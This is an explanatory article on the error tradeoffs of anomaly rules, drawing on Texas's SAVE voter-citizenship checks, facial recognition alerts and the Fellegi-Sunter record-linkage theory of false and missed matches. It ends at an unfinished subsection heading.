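# Error tradeoffs in anomaly rules that judge whether a record or action is legitimate

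## What is an anomaly rule, and in what ways can it be wrong?

SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, is a US federal system for looking up a person's citizenship or immigration status. Government agencies long used it to check whether foreign-born applicants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded it, and states can now run their entire voter rolls through it, using each voter's name, date of birth and last four digits of their Social Security number. Texas checked more than 18 million voters this way. That October its Secretary of State gave counties the names of 2,724 "potential noncitizens" to investigate, about 0.015% of the voters checked.

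One of the 2,724 was Anthony Nel, whose case is described in NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Nel was born in South Africa, moved to Texas at eight, and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. People who become citizens this way may never have their own certificate, and the agency that runs SAVE warns in a fact sheet that the system may then fail to confirm their citizenship. Denton County wrote to Nel, gave him 30 days to prove his citizenship, and cancelled his registration when the time ran out. His passport had expired and he was waiting for a new one, according to the Associated Press reporter Hanna (2026) in *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program*.

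When applied to a voter roll, SAVE is an *anomaly rule*, a rule that marks a record or an action as suspect because it is unusual or because it matches a suspect pattern or list. The mark is a *flag*, and it means only that the case may not be legitimate. Banks run such rules on card payments, websites on logins, security teams on network traffic, and AI developers on the actions of their software agents. Deciding what to do about a flag is meant to be a separate step. Texas told its counties to treat SAVE's results as weak matches and to investigate. But NPR reported that most of the counties that one association of election officials heard from relied on a mailed notice. Under the state's election code, officials cancel the registration of anyone who does not answer within 30 days, so a voter who never opens the letter can lose their registration because of the flag alone.

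### Rare, anomalous, illegitimate

People arguing about anomaly rules often confuse three properties. A case is rare if few cases like it occur. It is anomalous if it departs from the written or learned pattern that the rule treats as normal. It is illegitimate if it breaks the law or policy that applies to it, as a noncitizen's voter registration does. A case can have any one of these properties without the other two.

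Roughly one voter in 1,461 has a 29 February birthday. These records are rare but otherwise normal, since the date is valid and a citizenship check can find them as easily as any others.

A nightly backup is routine and legitimate, but it is still anomalous because it copies a lot of data when hardly anyone is working, which is unlike ordinary use and resembles theft. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested attack detectors on a simulated corporate network that deliberately included backups and engineers responding to real incidents as harmless activity that resembles an attack. The engineers' activity is hard for a detector to judge because an engineer who uses emergency access during an outage can leave much the same trace as an insider who abuses that access, and the difference is whether there was an outage.

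Network scanning is the opposite case because it happens all the time, yet many sites consider it hostile. An outside machine tries thousands of addresses in search of a way in. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, cite logs from one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory when 138 outside hosts each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Those hosts made about eight million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. A detector trained on raw traffic like this will treat scanning as normal.

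Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper, which founded anomaly detection in computer security, was based on the expectation that an intruder's use of a system would look abnormal. Gates and Taylor point out that much of the later work also assumed the converse, that abnormal use is probably an intrusion, which is a different claim with much less support. They cite a study of network traffic that sorted the anomalies it could detect into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages, very large file transfers and "flash crowds", which are sudden rushes of ordinary visitors to a popular site. So even if intrusions do look abnormal, a rule that flags abnormal use could still flag mostly harmless events.

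The standard definition of an anomaly leaves out legitimacy, so it does not help here. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Let p(x) be the probability density of normal cases at the point x, which is high where normal cases are common. The anomalies are the points where p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold that someone has to choose. The formula includes the distribution of normal cases, but not what illegitimate cases look like or how many there are.

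Some authors distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, and a newly created breed is a novelty. The review then drops the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. That is sensible in a survey of methods, but it is worse for the person whose record is judged, because a rule of this kind cannot distinguish a rare but legitimate record, like the LaPerm, from one that does not belong, like the dog.

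The LaPerms are what matter most in the study of these rules. A *rare legitimate case* is one that is unusual and in order. A traveller who checks e-mail from a hotel computer abroad, and sets off a login alarm, is one example. Another comes from Denton County, where the elections administrator looked into four of the flagged voters and found, as The Texas Tribune reported, that one of them had become a citizen just a month before. (The other three had naturalised between 2020 and 2023, so recency explains only part of the trouble.)

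Whether the same data are legitimate can also depend on the site. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site may forbid and a university may consider normal. A detector with the same settings at both sites would then perform well at one and poorly at the other.

### Two families of rule

Some anomaly rules flag a case because it matches a list or pattern of bad cases. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez was told at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, that he could not buy a car on credit because his name was on the government's "terrorist list". His name only resembled one on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021), and the class action that followed covered 8,185 people with false information of this kind in their credit files. Police cameras that compare passing faces with a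 watchlist work the same way, as do "signatures" in computer security. Canale used 29 signatures, each a known-bad pattern to compare with one event at a time.

Other rules flag a case because it departs from what is normal, or because it fails to match a list of good cases. Canale also tested detectors that learn a baseline for each person, device and service, then flag a new pairing or a volume far from the average. SAVE's citizenship check is mostly a rule of this type. SAVE did not confirm that Nel was a citizen, and Texas treated that as a reason for suspicion, although he was not on any list of foreign infiltrators.

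Matching against known bad cases wrongly flags legitimate cases that resemble them and misses bad cases that nobody has listed yet. As Gates and Taylor note, an attack has to exist before anyone can write a signature for it. Matching against known good cases wrongly flags legitimate cases when the list is incomplete or out of date, and it passes bad cases that look ordinary enough, as a capable attacker will try to make them look. More identifying detail would have helped Ramirez, but it would have done little for Nel if the record that should have confirmed him was missing or out of date.

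Real systems mix the families. SAVE also looks for voters who have died, and in that check a match raises the flag. Hanna describes Domingo Garcia, a Dallas lawyer who had voted regularly for 50 years when officials cancelled his registration without explanation. He suspects that they had him listed as dead. The citizenship check can also involve a match in some cases, since someone in Nel's position may still appear in a government database as a green card holder, which is in effect a match with a list of noncitizens.

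### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Any rule that either flags or passes a case has four possible outcomes. The letters stand for the number of cases in each cell.

| | Case is illegitimate | Case is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule flags it** | correct flag (a) | false alarm (b) |
| **Rule passes it** | miss (c) | correct pass (d) |

A *false alarm* is a legitimate case that the rule flags, and a *miss* is an illegitimate case that it passes. Four rates follow:

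- The *false alarm rate* is b / (b + d), the share of all legitimate cases that the rule flags.
- The *miss rate* is c / (a + c), the share of all illegitimate cases that the rule passes.
- The *base rate* is (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), the share of all the cases examined that are illegitimate.
- *Precision* is a / (a + b), the share of flagged cases that are illegitimate.

The false alarm rate and the complement of precision are easy to confuse because both count the same people, b, in the numerator. The false alarm rate divides b by the number of people in good standing, which for a voter roll is in the millions, while the complement of precision divides b by the much smaller number of people flagged.

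Denton County shows how hard it can be to fill in the cells. NPR reported that by December 2025 the county had sent notices to 84 flagged voters. Fourteen had proved their citizenship. Another fourteen had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and the county had registered them by mistake. The remaining 56, including Nel, had lost their registrations because they had not replied. If all 56 were citizens, precision was 14 out of 84, or 17%. If all of them except Nel were noncitizens, it was 69 out of 84, or 82%. The miss rate can't be calculated from these figures, because they include nobody whom SAVE passed.

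In public statements, "accuracy" may refer to almost any of these measures. Its textbook meaning is the share of all decisions that are right, (a + d) divided by the total. This share is close to useless when illegitimate cases are rare. If one registration in 10,000 is improper, a rule that never flags anyone is right 99.99% of the time but misses every improper registration.

When police forces call a face-matching system accurate, they tend to mean that its false alarm rate is low. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* calls the force's cameras "effective and accurate", citing a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or ten false alerts from more than three million faces. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false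 alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is also a false alarm rate of about 0.0003%, but with a precision of zero. A single alert is weak evidence about precision, and the Met's is presumably far better, given the more than 2,100 arrests it reports in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Still, two forces can have the same false alarm rate and very different shares of correct alerts. Neither the false alarm rate nor precision measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

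The agency reported that SAVE's accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before. The Washington Times (2026) explains that this is how often staff got the answer right when they reviewed records by hand, so it is neither the false alarm rate nor the precision of the automatic check. In Travis County, Texas, officials said that the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 voters flagged there. If those verifications were sound, precision in the county was at most 33%. A wider examination, reported in News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026), found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens, which implies a precision of 78%. These figures can all be correct, because the first measures manual review and the other two cover different groups of flagged people.

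An error rate is also an average, and false alarms are seldom spread evenly across groups. A citizen whose status came through a parent's naturalisation runs a risk of being wrongly flagged by SAVE that someone with a US birth certificate mostly avoids. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. It is hard to establish much either way from ten cases.

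### Moving the threshold

Many rules score how suspect each case looks, then flag every case at or above some threshold. In an invented example, a rule scores ten cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Six are legitimate, with scores of 5, 12, 20, 38, 47 and 68. Four are illegitimate, with scores of 31, 55, 80 and 93.

| Flag scores of at least | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
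| 75 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| 50 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| 30 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 30 removes both misses and adds three false alarms. No setting removes both kinds of error, because the legitimate case at 68 looks more suspect than the illegitimate ones at 31 and 55. That case could be last month's new citizen. To spare it without letting the other two through, the rule would need better evidence, something that changes the order of the scores, and moving the cut-off cannot supply that. The last column is worth a glance too. Thresholds of 75 and 50 are equally "accurate" in the textbook sense, though one lets through twice as many illegitimate cases and the other flags somebody who did nothing wrong. (Four bad cases in ten is also a far higher base rate than any voter roll has, which flatters the precision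 column.)

Record linkage is the problem of deciding whether records in two files describe the same person. Its theory is useful here because it treats this same decision with explicit error rates, fixed in advance. Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage*, the 1969 paper that gave the problem its mathematical form, also allows a third answer besides "link" and "non-link". When the evidence is insufficient, a rule can leave a pair undecided as a "possible link".

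## How does record-linkage theory turn evidence into a decision?

Fellegi and Sunter supplied the theory for a method that already worked. Ten years earlier, *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959) described a computer program that matched births in British Columbia to the parents' marriages. Three of the four researchers worked for Atomic Energy of Canada, and the team wanted family histories to study hereditary disease and the later health of people exposed to low doses of radiation. They had punched cards for the 34,138 births of 1955 and for 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955. The birth and marriage cards had no identifying number in common, but both recorded surnames, initials, birthplaces and, for about half of the marriages, ages.

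None of these details was fully reliable. Clerks spelled the same surname in two ways, and parents sometimes gave a middle name first. About one in ten pairs of cards from the same couple disagreed on some detail, and for stillbirths it was one in four. A rule that required perfect agreement would have missed all of these pairs. A lax rule would have wrongly linked unrelated couples, since those with common surnames can agree on many details by chance.

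The team weighted each agreement by how rarely it happens by chance. Two cards that both give British Columbia as the birthplace of husband and wife are weak evidence that the couple is the same, while two that both give Switzerland for the husband and New Zealand for the wife are strong evidence. The team wrote each weight as the base-2 logarithm of the odds, so that the computer only had to add. A total of +4 means odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a link, and −4 means 16 to 1 against.

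The computer found about 98.3% of the true links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were spurious. The true spurious rate may be slightly higher, because the team checked full Christian names on the original registration forms only for pairs whose total lay between −10 and +10 (odds of less than about 1,000 to 1 either way) and would have missed mistakes outside that range. Using ages as extra evidence reduced both kinds of error. In a sample of 2,174 true links, it cut the number of spurious links from 26 to 4 and the number of true links lost from 5 to 1.

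### Comparison vectors and error levels

Fellegi and Sunter start from every pair made of one record from each file. A pair is *matched* if both records describe the same person and *unmatched* if they do not. Nobody can observe this directly, but a computer can compare the two records field by field. The list of results is the *comparison vector*, usually written γ, which might show that surname and birth date agree but postcode differs. An entry can carry more detail, such as "surname agrees and is Brown" or "city agrees but street does not", and it can record that a field is blank.

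Each vector has two probabilities. The *m-probability*, m(γ), is the chance of getting that vector when the pair is matched. The *u-probability*, u(γ), is the chance of getting it when the pair is unmatched. Their quotient m/u is the *likelihood ratio*. Because m(γ) assumes the pair is matched, it is not the chance that a pair with that vector is a match.

For each vector a linkage rule then chooses link, non-link or possible link. The possible links go to a person for checking and make up the *review band*. Two mistakes can occur. A *false match* links records of different people, and a *missed match* fails to link records of the same person. Fellegi and Sunter fix the chance of each beforehand:

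- μ (mu) is the chance of linking a pair that is unmatched. It equals the sum of u(γ) over all the vectors that the rule links.
- λ (lambda) is the chance of declaring a non-link when the pair is matched. It equals the sum of m(γ) over all the vectors that the rule declares non-links.

Each error level is a share of one kind of pair, just as the false alarm rate is a share of legitimate cases only. Unmatched pairs are so numerous that even a low μ, the share of them wrongly linked, can permit many false matches. The British Columbia files form about 3.9 billion pairs, of which at most 34,138 can be matched, since a birth comes from at most one marriage. A μ of one in a million would therefore permit about 3,900 false matches.

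Rules with the same two error levels can still differ in how many record pairs they leave undecided. Fellegi and Sunter call these undecided pairs "possible links" and define the best rule as the one that produces the fewest of them. They chose this aim because manual checking is expensive and a procedure that sends most pairs to a clerk is of little use.

### The theorem and why it holds

To build the best rule, list all the comparison vectors in order of m/u, with the highest ratio first. Starting at the top, link every vector until the running total of u reaches μ. Starting at the bottom, declare non-links until the running total of m reaches λ. Whatever remains in the middle is the review band. This is the same as putting two thresholds on the ratio, linking above the upper one and rejecting below the lower one. The theorem is that no other rule with the same μ and λ, working from the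 same comparisons, leaves fewer pairs undecided. (If a running total would overshoot partway through a vector, the rule picks at random among the pairs with that vector, so as to hit the level exactly.)

A small invented case with only two fields makes the argument easier to follow.

| Comparison vector | m (share of matched pairs) | u (share of unmatched pairs) | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname and postcode agree | 76% | 0.001% | 76,000 |
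| Only surname agrees | 19% | 0.499% | 38 |
| Only postcode agrees | 4% | 0.199% | 20 |
| Neither agrees | 1% | 99.301% | 0.01 |

Let μ be 0.5% and λ be 1%. The best rule links the first two rows, rejects the last and leaves the third for review, so a clerk has to look at 4% of the matched pairs. Suppose an official trusts postcodes more than surnames and links the first and third rows instead. Those links account for 0.2% of the permitted 0.5%, so the official can also link about 60% of the pairs in the second row. The two rules then have the same error rates, but the official's rule links only 91.4% of the matched pairs, compared with 95% under the best rule, and leaves 7.6% for the clerk.

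The general proof is this exchange written out for any number of vectors:

1. A rival rule that links different vectors must give up some near the top of the order and take in others from lower down.
2. Both rules have the same μ, so the vectors given up and the vectors taken in have the same total u.
3. Every vector given up has at least as high a ratio m/u as every vector taken in. With equal totals of u, the vectors given up must therefore hold at least as much m. So the rival links no more of the matched pairs than the best rule does.
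4. Both rules wrongly reject the same share λ of the matched pairs. The rest of the matched pairs are undecided, and the rival has at least as many of these.
5. The same exchange at the bottom of the order, with m and u trading places, shows that the rival also leaves at least as many unmatched pairs undecided.

Fellegi and Sunter point out that their rule amounts to running the likelihood-ratio test of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson twice. Neyman and Pearson fixed the chance of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis and looked for the test that most often rejects it when it is false. For two simple hypotheses, the best test rejects when the likelihood ratio passes a cut-off. Declaring a link means rejecting the hypothesis "these are different people" at significance level μ, and declaring a non-link means rejecting "this is one person" at level λ. A pair goes to review if neither test rejects its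 hypothesis.

A rule with a single threshold is the special case in which no pairs are left to review. In the example, raising λ from 1% to 5% produces this case because the rule can then reject the third row too. Fellegi and Sunter call error levels above this point inadmissible, since a rule with fewer errors already decides every pair.

*Machine Learning and Record Linkage*, by William Winkler of the US Census Bureau, describes how the method worked in the 1990 census. About 200 people reviewed the band of undecided pairs over three to six weeks, and about 0.2% of the links were false. Planners had expected mostly manual matching to take 3,000 people six months, with a false match rate of up to 5%. The pairs in the band were mainly members of one household whose records lacked both a first name and an age, which a careful person would also find hard to judge. In one week the band grew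 in three regions because two keypunch operators had bypassed the checks on year of birth, so nobody could compare ages on the records they had typed.

### From a ratio to a sum of weights

The theorem is hard to apply because there are so many vectors. An example in Tepping's *A Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968) uses only five fields (surname, given name, house number, street and postal code) with a few possible results for each, yet it produces 360 vectors. Estimating m and u separately for each vector would be hopeless with realistic files.

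Fellegi and Sunter therefore assume that the fields are independent within each kind of pair. Among matched pairs, an error in the name makes an error in the address no more likely. Among unmatched pairs, a chance agreement on name makes a chance agreement on address no more likely. The m-probability of the whole vector is then the product of the m-probabilities of its fields, and the same goes for u. Taking logarithms turns the product of the ratios into a sum:

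log(m/u) = log(m₁/u₁) + log(m₂/u₂) + … + log(m_K/u_K)

Each term is the *weight* of one field. Tepping's 360 vectors now need only 17 weights, one for each possible result in each field.

Suppose two records agree on surname, first name and birth date but have different postcodes. The m and u values in this table are illustrative. Postcodes agree in 80% of matched pairs and 0.2% of unmatched pairs, so the probabilities of disagreement are 0.20 and 0.998.

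| Field | Result | m | u | m/u | Weight (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | +7.6 |
| First name | agrees | 0.92 | 0.01 | 92 | +6.5 |
| Birth date | agrees | 0.97 | 0.00005 | 19,400 | +14.2 |
| Postcode | differs | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.2 | −2.3 |
| Whole vector | | 0.17 | 0.0000000025 | about 68 million | +26.0 |

This vector is about 68 million times as likely to come from two records of the same person as from records of two different people. The different postcode reduces this likelihood ratio by a factor of only five, because people move house and a fifth of matched pairs have different postcodes. A different birth date would have reduced it by a factor of about 33, because birth dates do not change and only an error can make them disagree. Fellegi and Sunter give a blank field a weight of zero because they assume that a name is as likely to be missing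 from a matched pair as from an unmatched one.

The table uses one weight for any surname, which wastes information. Let p be the share of people who have a particular surname. Leaving errors aside, two records of one person will both show that name with a probability of roughly p. For two people chosen at random, the probability is p × p. The ratio is p/p², or 1/p. Agreement on a name that one person in 100 has therefore multiplies the odds of a match by 100, while agreement on a name that one in 100,000 has multiplies them by 100,000. Winkler's *Matching and Record Linkage* gives the example of "Vijayan", which distinguishes people better than "Smith" in a file where it is less common. The frequencies have to suit the place, because a French surname that is distinctive in most cities may be common in Montreal.

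Researchers still use the same ratio and thresholds. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset that merges air accident records from many national authorities, treats the merging as such a linkage problem. It cites Enamorado and colleagues, who estimated the model's parameters on nationwide voter files of more than 160 million records each.

### Blocking

The theorem assumes that the computer compares every pair, which it almost never does. Newcombe's machine needed about three seconds for each comparison, so 3.9 billion pairs would have taken about 370 years. The usual solution is *blocking*, which means comparing only pairs that agree on a chosen field and treating all others as non-links.

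Newcombe and colleagues blocked on the surnames of both husband and wife, after reducing each name to a Soundex code. The code keeps the first letter and turns the following consonants into up to three digits. Similar sounds share a digit, so many misspellings leave the code unchanged. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) reproduces a later example in which a husband is "Ayad" on one record and "Ayot" on the other, and both names become A300. In the first fifth of the British Columbia files, the computer had to compare only 6,375 of about 141 million possible pairs.

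Fellegi and Sunter show that blocking makes false matches rarer and missed matches more common. False matches become rarer because some unmatched pairs that the full rule would have linked are never compared. μ falls by the sum of u over the vectors outside the block that the full rule would have linked. λ rises by the sum of m over the vectors outside the block that the full rule would have linked or sent to review. If an official blocks on postcode, nobody compares the two records in the table above, so their ratio of 68 million is never calculated. With an m of 0.80 for postcode, the same happens to a fifth of all matched pairs.

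In British Columbia, the method lost 1.72% of the true links, and blocking caused 1.6 percentage points of that loss, before the computer had weighed any evidence. A good blocking field is one that people rarely report differently and that still divides the file finely. Newcombe's *Record Linking* (1967) compared full surnames with Soundex codes on both counts. Full surnames divided the file about as finely as 512 equal blocks would, and they differed in 2.2% of matched pairs. Soundex codes divided it only about as finely as 256 equal blocks, but they differed in just 0.8% of pairs.

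Another remedy is to go through the files several times, with a different blocking rule each time, and keep any pair that comes up at least once. Winkler tested this on lists of petroleum sellers, using 3,050 difficult matches that had taken intensive manual review to find. The best two blocking rules together missed 15.1% of them, and adding a third reduced that to 3.7%. An error rate calculated only from the pairs a linkage system compared does not include these missed matches.

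### The missing prior

Fellegi and Sunter emphasize that neither the theorem nor its proof uses the prior probabilities, meaning the shares of matched and unmatched pairs before anyone looks at the evidence. The exchange argument treats matched and unmatched pairs separately. The best rule does better than the alternatives in both groups, so it does better whatever their proportions.

The probability that a particular link is correct depends on the share of all pairs that are matches. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair is a match are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Take two files of a million records each, which form a trillion pairs. If the files cover the same million people, the prior odds are about one in a million, and a ratio of 68 million turns them into 68 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. If only 10,000 people appear in both files, the prior odds are one in 100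 million, and the same ratio gives a probability of about 40%. μ, λ and both thresholds are the same in the two cases. Newcombe and colleagues made a similar point in 1959, when they warned that spurious links would grow in proportion to the size of the marriage file.

The theorem shows how to sort the evidence and how to leave the least work for clerks once someone has chosen the two error levels, but not whether those levels are sensible for the files at hand. Fellegi and Sunter acknowledge that the situation would change for anyone who wanted to minimise the total chance of error, or a loss that weights some mistakes more heavily. The best thresholds would then depend on how common matched pairs are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

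### Dependent fields and competing pairs

Most criticism of the model concerns its assumptions, most obviously the assumption that fields are independent. Relatives tend to share both a surname and an address. If a father and son with the same name live together, their records agree on surname, first name and postcode and differ on birth date. On the figures above, this gives a ratio of about 210,000 in favour of their being one person, which is far too high. If one in 20 of the different people who share a postcode also share a surname, when independence would imply one in 200, the ratio is ten times too large for this reason alone. The custom of naming sons after fathers inflates it further. Winkler reports that in census data the departures from independence were moderate among matched pairs but dramatic among unmatched ones, such as husbands and wives or brothers and sisters at one address.

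The harm from assuming that fields are independent seems to depend on how well they distinguish people. Fellegi and Sunter expected the rule to work well as long as the records contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues that broadly supports this. A model that allowed for dependence was more accurate than the simple one when the fields distinguished people poorly, but about equally accurate when they distinguished people well.

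The other objection, which is harder to fix, is that Fellegi and Sunter's rule considers each pair on its own. In many tasks each person appears at most once in each file, so a record can have at most one partner, yet the rule can link one death record to two voters. Tepping listed this as a limitation of his own model in 1968. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) adds that the conditions for the rule's optimality do not hold in such tasks. The proof assumes that the decision about a pair depends only on that pair's comparison vector, but when records can have only one partner, it also depends on what is decided about the competing pairs.

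Matthew Jaro had proposed a fix in 1989, while matching a test census against a follow-up survey. The computer first finds the set of one-to-one links with the largest total weight, then applies the thresholds to those links. Sadinle shows that, under an independence assumption, the first step gives the most likely matching of the two files. But the choice of link can be arbitrary. In Sadinle's example, one file contains a John Doe born in 1990, with no day or month given. The other contains John M. Doe, John H. Doe and John G. Doe, all born that year. If the three weights are equal and positive, Jaro's method picks one of the three records arbitrarily.

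Sadinle instead estimates the whole matching at once. The method calculates the probability of each possible partner for each record, given everything else in the files, and assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and a smaller loss to leaving a record undecided. If the three John Does are equally likely, none can have a probability above one half, so the record can go to a person for review. This keeps Fellegi and Sunter's third option while respecting the one-to-one limit. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (2025) uses Sadinle's version of the model to link files before analysing them.

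Sadinle compared the two approaches on simulated files of 500 records, each with four fields, with errors in one, two or three of the fields. When the files covered the same people, the older approach did very well, even with Jaro's repair as its only safeguard. When only 10% of the people appeared in both files, a large share of its links were false. Adding a review band with μ at 0.0025 barely helped. Two such files form about 250,000 unmatched pairs, so a μ of 0.0025 would permit about 625 false matches when there are only 50 true ones. Sadinle's method did much better and left fewer records undecided.

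The successful version used a prior that let it estimate from the data how many people the two files had in common and require stronger evidence when there were few. The one-to-one limit does not explain its success, because both methods in the comparison respected that limit. Sadinle also tried a Bayesian version that treated every possible matching of the files as equally likely, and it performed virtually the same as the older approach.

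## What does the theory show about simple rules that flag rare but legitimate cases?

In Sadinle's simulations, the older linkage method failed at linking two files when 10% of the people appeared in both. Searching for people who voted twice is a harder version of this task, because far fewer people vote in two US states at the same election and public voter files consistently give only first name, last name and date of birth.

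For several years, many states relied on the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program, run by the Kansas Secretary of State. Each member state sent in its voter roll and got back a list of its registrations that shared a first name, last name and birth date with a registration in another member state. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program handled more than 45 million records in 2012 and flagged more than a million. A simple rule is enough to turn such a list into accusations: if two registrations share a name and birth date, the same person voted twice.

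### The simple rule as a linkage rule

In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, this rule uses a comparison vector with three entries (first name, last name, birth date), each of which either agrees or differs, so there are eight possible vectors. The rule links the one with full agreement, declares the other seven non-links, and has no review band. Its threshold lies somewhere between the likelihood ratio of full agreement and that of the next vector down, but nobody has stated the threshold or worked out the error levels μ and λ that it implies.

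Its worst fault is that "name agrees" covers both names held by ten voters and names held by ten thousand. Suppose an election has 100 million votes, birth dates are spread evenly over 20,000 days, and one voter in 4,000 votes twice.

| Voters who have the full name | Likelihood ratio | Pairs of strangers with the same birth date | Double voters | Share of matching pairs that are double votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
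| 10,000 | 200 million | 2,500 | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 4 billion | 6.2 | 0.125 | 2% |
| 10 | 200 billion | 0.002 | 0.0025 | about half |

The simple rule gives the same result in all three rows, although the evidence in the last row is a thousand times as strong as in the first.

It also rejects some pairs that are better evidence than the ones it links. Say that clerks mistype one digit of the birth date in 4% of true matches, and that one pair of strangers in 1,000 has birth dates that differ by one digit. A one-digit difference then multiplies the odds of a match by 40, while an identical birth date multiplies them by about 19,000. For a name that ten voters have, the one-digit difference leaves a ratio of 400 million. For a name that 10,000 voters have, an identical birth date gives only about 190 million. By the exchange argument behind the theorem, an official who stopped linking some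 of the common names and linked the rare names with a typing slip instead would find about twice as many double voters for each false match. (Neither kind of pair would be convincing by itself in a file this large.)

Indiana later wrote a more detailed rule into law. As published on FindLaw, it requires the same first name, last name and birth date, plus a "confidence factor" of at least 75 points. A birth date earns 25 points, each of the two names 15, the last four digits of a Social Security number 10, a street address 10 and a middle name 5. These are linkage weights, but legislators set them without using m and u. The last four digits agree by chance in one pair of strangers in 10,000, so they are almost as informative as a birth date, but they earn less than half as many points. They earn the same as a street address, which will rarely match if someone has moved to another state. A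 match on "Smith" also earns as much as a match on a surname that only one family has. A pair that agrees on all three names, birth date and last four digits scores 70 and fails, unless two blank suffixes count as agreement.

A review band would catch the doubtful pairs, provided the reviewer has new information to look at. Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, doubts that human judgment can improve on the weights if the clerk sees only the fields the computer has already compared. Indiana's voter registration system let county officials mark each Crosscheck match as "match approved", "match rejected" or "research needed". But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson et al* (2020) records that officials generally looked only at the data the state had sent them, that they had no written guidance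 to look further, and that some counties approved every match.

### Which way the match runs

Fellegi and Sunter distinguish two errors, the false match and the missed match. Who each error harms depends on whether the list holds disqualified or eligible people.

| The rule compares people with | A false match causes | A missed match causes |
|---|---|---|
| a list of disqualified people, and flags a match | a false alarm | a miss |
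| a list of eligible people, and flags the absence of a match | a miss | a false alarm |

When a rule checks voters against a list of people who have died, it is more likely to wrongly flag living voters who have common names. Requiring more fields to match reduces these errors but leaves more dead voters on the roll.

A rule that checks voters against a list of eligible people can wrongly flag those whose own records disagree because they married, use a hyphen inconsistently, spell a transliterated name in two ways, or had their name mistyped. Stricter matching here flags more of these voters. If errors were as common as in Newcombe's British Columbia files, a rule that required perfect agreement would flag about a tenth of the people in good standing. Some US states had rules of this kind before the 2008 elections. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called them "no match, no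 vote" policies and sued Florida over one, arguing that they disenfranchised voters for "common but meaningless errors".

Crosscheck fits the table poorly, because being on another state's roll does not disqualify anyone. Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-State Strategic Voting*, estimate that 3% of US voters are registered in two states. Most of them have presumably just moved, and registering in a new state does not always cancel the old registration. So the rule can link two records correctly and still raise a false alarm. According to Justia's summary of *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019), a federal appeals court made this objection to Indiana's law, saying that the state had equated double registration with double voting, which is quite different.

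### A small group can supply most of the false alarms

The u-probability has so far been one number for each comparison vector. In practice it is an average over all sorts of people. The same holds for rules that link no records, if u stands for the chance that a legitimate case triggers a flag and m for the chance that an illegitimate case does. Let r be the share of legitimate cases that are unusual. Then:

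u = (1 − r) × u(ordinary) + r × u(unusual)

In another example with invented numbers, customers travelling abroad make 1% of a bank's legitimate logins. The bank's login alarm goes off for 0.01% of ordinary logins and 5% of travellers' logins. Out of a million legitimate logins, 990,000 are ordinary and produce 99 false alarms, while 10,000 come from travellers and produce 500. Travellers therefore account for 83% of the false alarms, and u is about 0.06%.

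If the alarm catches 60% of thieves, its overall likelihood ratio is about 1,000. The ratio is 6,000 for an alarm on an ordinary customer's login and 12 for one on a traveller's, so the overall figure fits neither group well. The bank would do better to record whether the customer is abroad and add this to the comparison vector, because the theorem can only distinguish cases whose vectors differ.

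A small test may not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 legitimate logins would contain about ten from travellers, and there is about a 55% chance that none of the logins would trigger the alarm. The bank could then easily conclude that it has no false alarms.

The unusual group accounts for more than half of the false alarms when the rule flags its members more than (1 − r)/r times as often as it flags everyone else, where r is the group's share of legitimate cases. For a group that makes up 1% of those cases, the threshold is 99 times. Ratios that large are common when the rule tests for the feature that makes the group unusual.

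The US Census Bureau found a pattern of this kind when it searched the whole 2000 census for duplicate person records. Ikeda and Porter report in *Initial Results from a Nationwide BigMatch Matching of 2000 Census Data* that most of the apparent false matches involved the most common surnames and the most common Hispanic surnames, especially when the two records came from different states. The frequency of the first name made little difference.

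### Twins, namesakes and shared surnames

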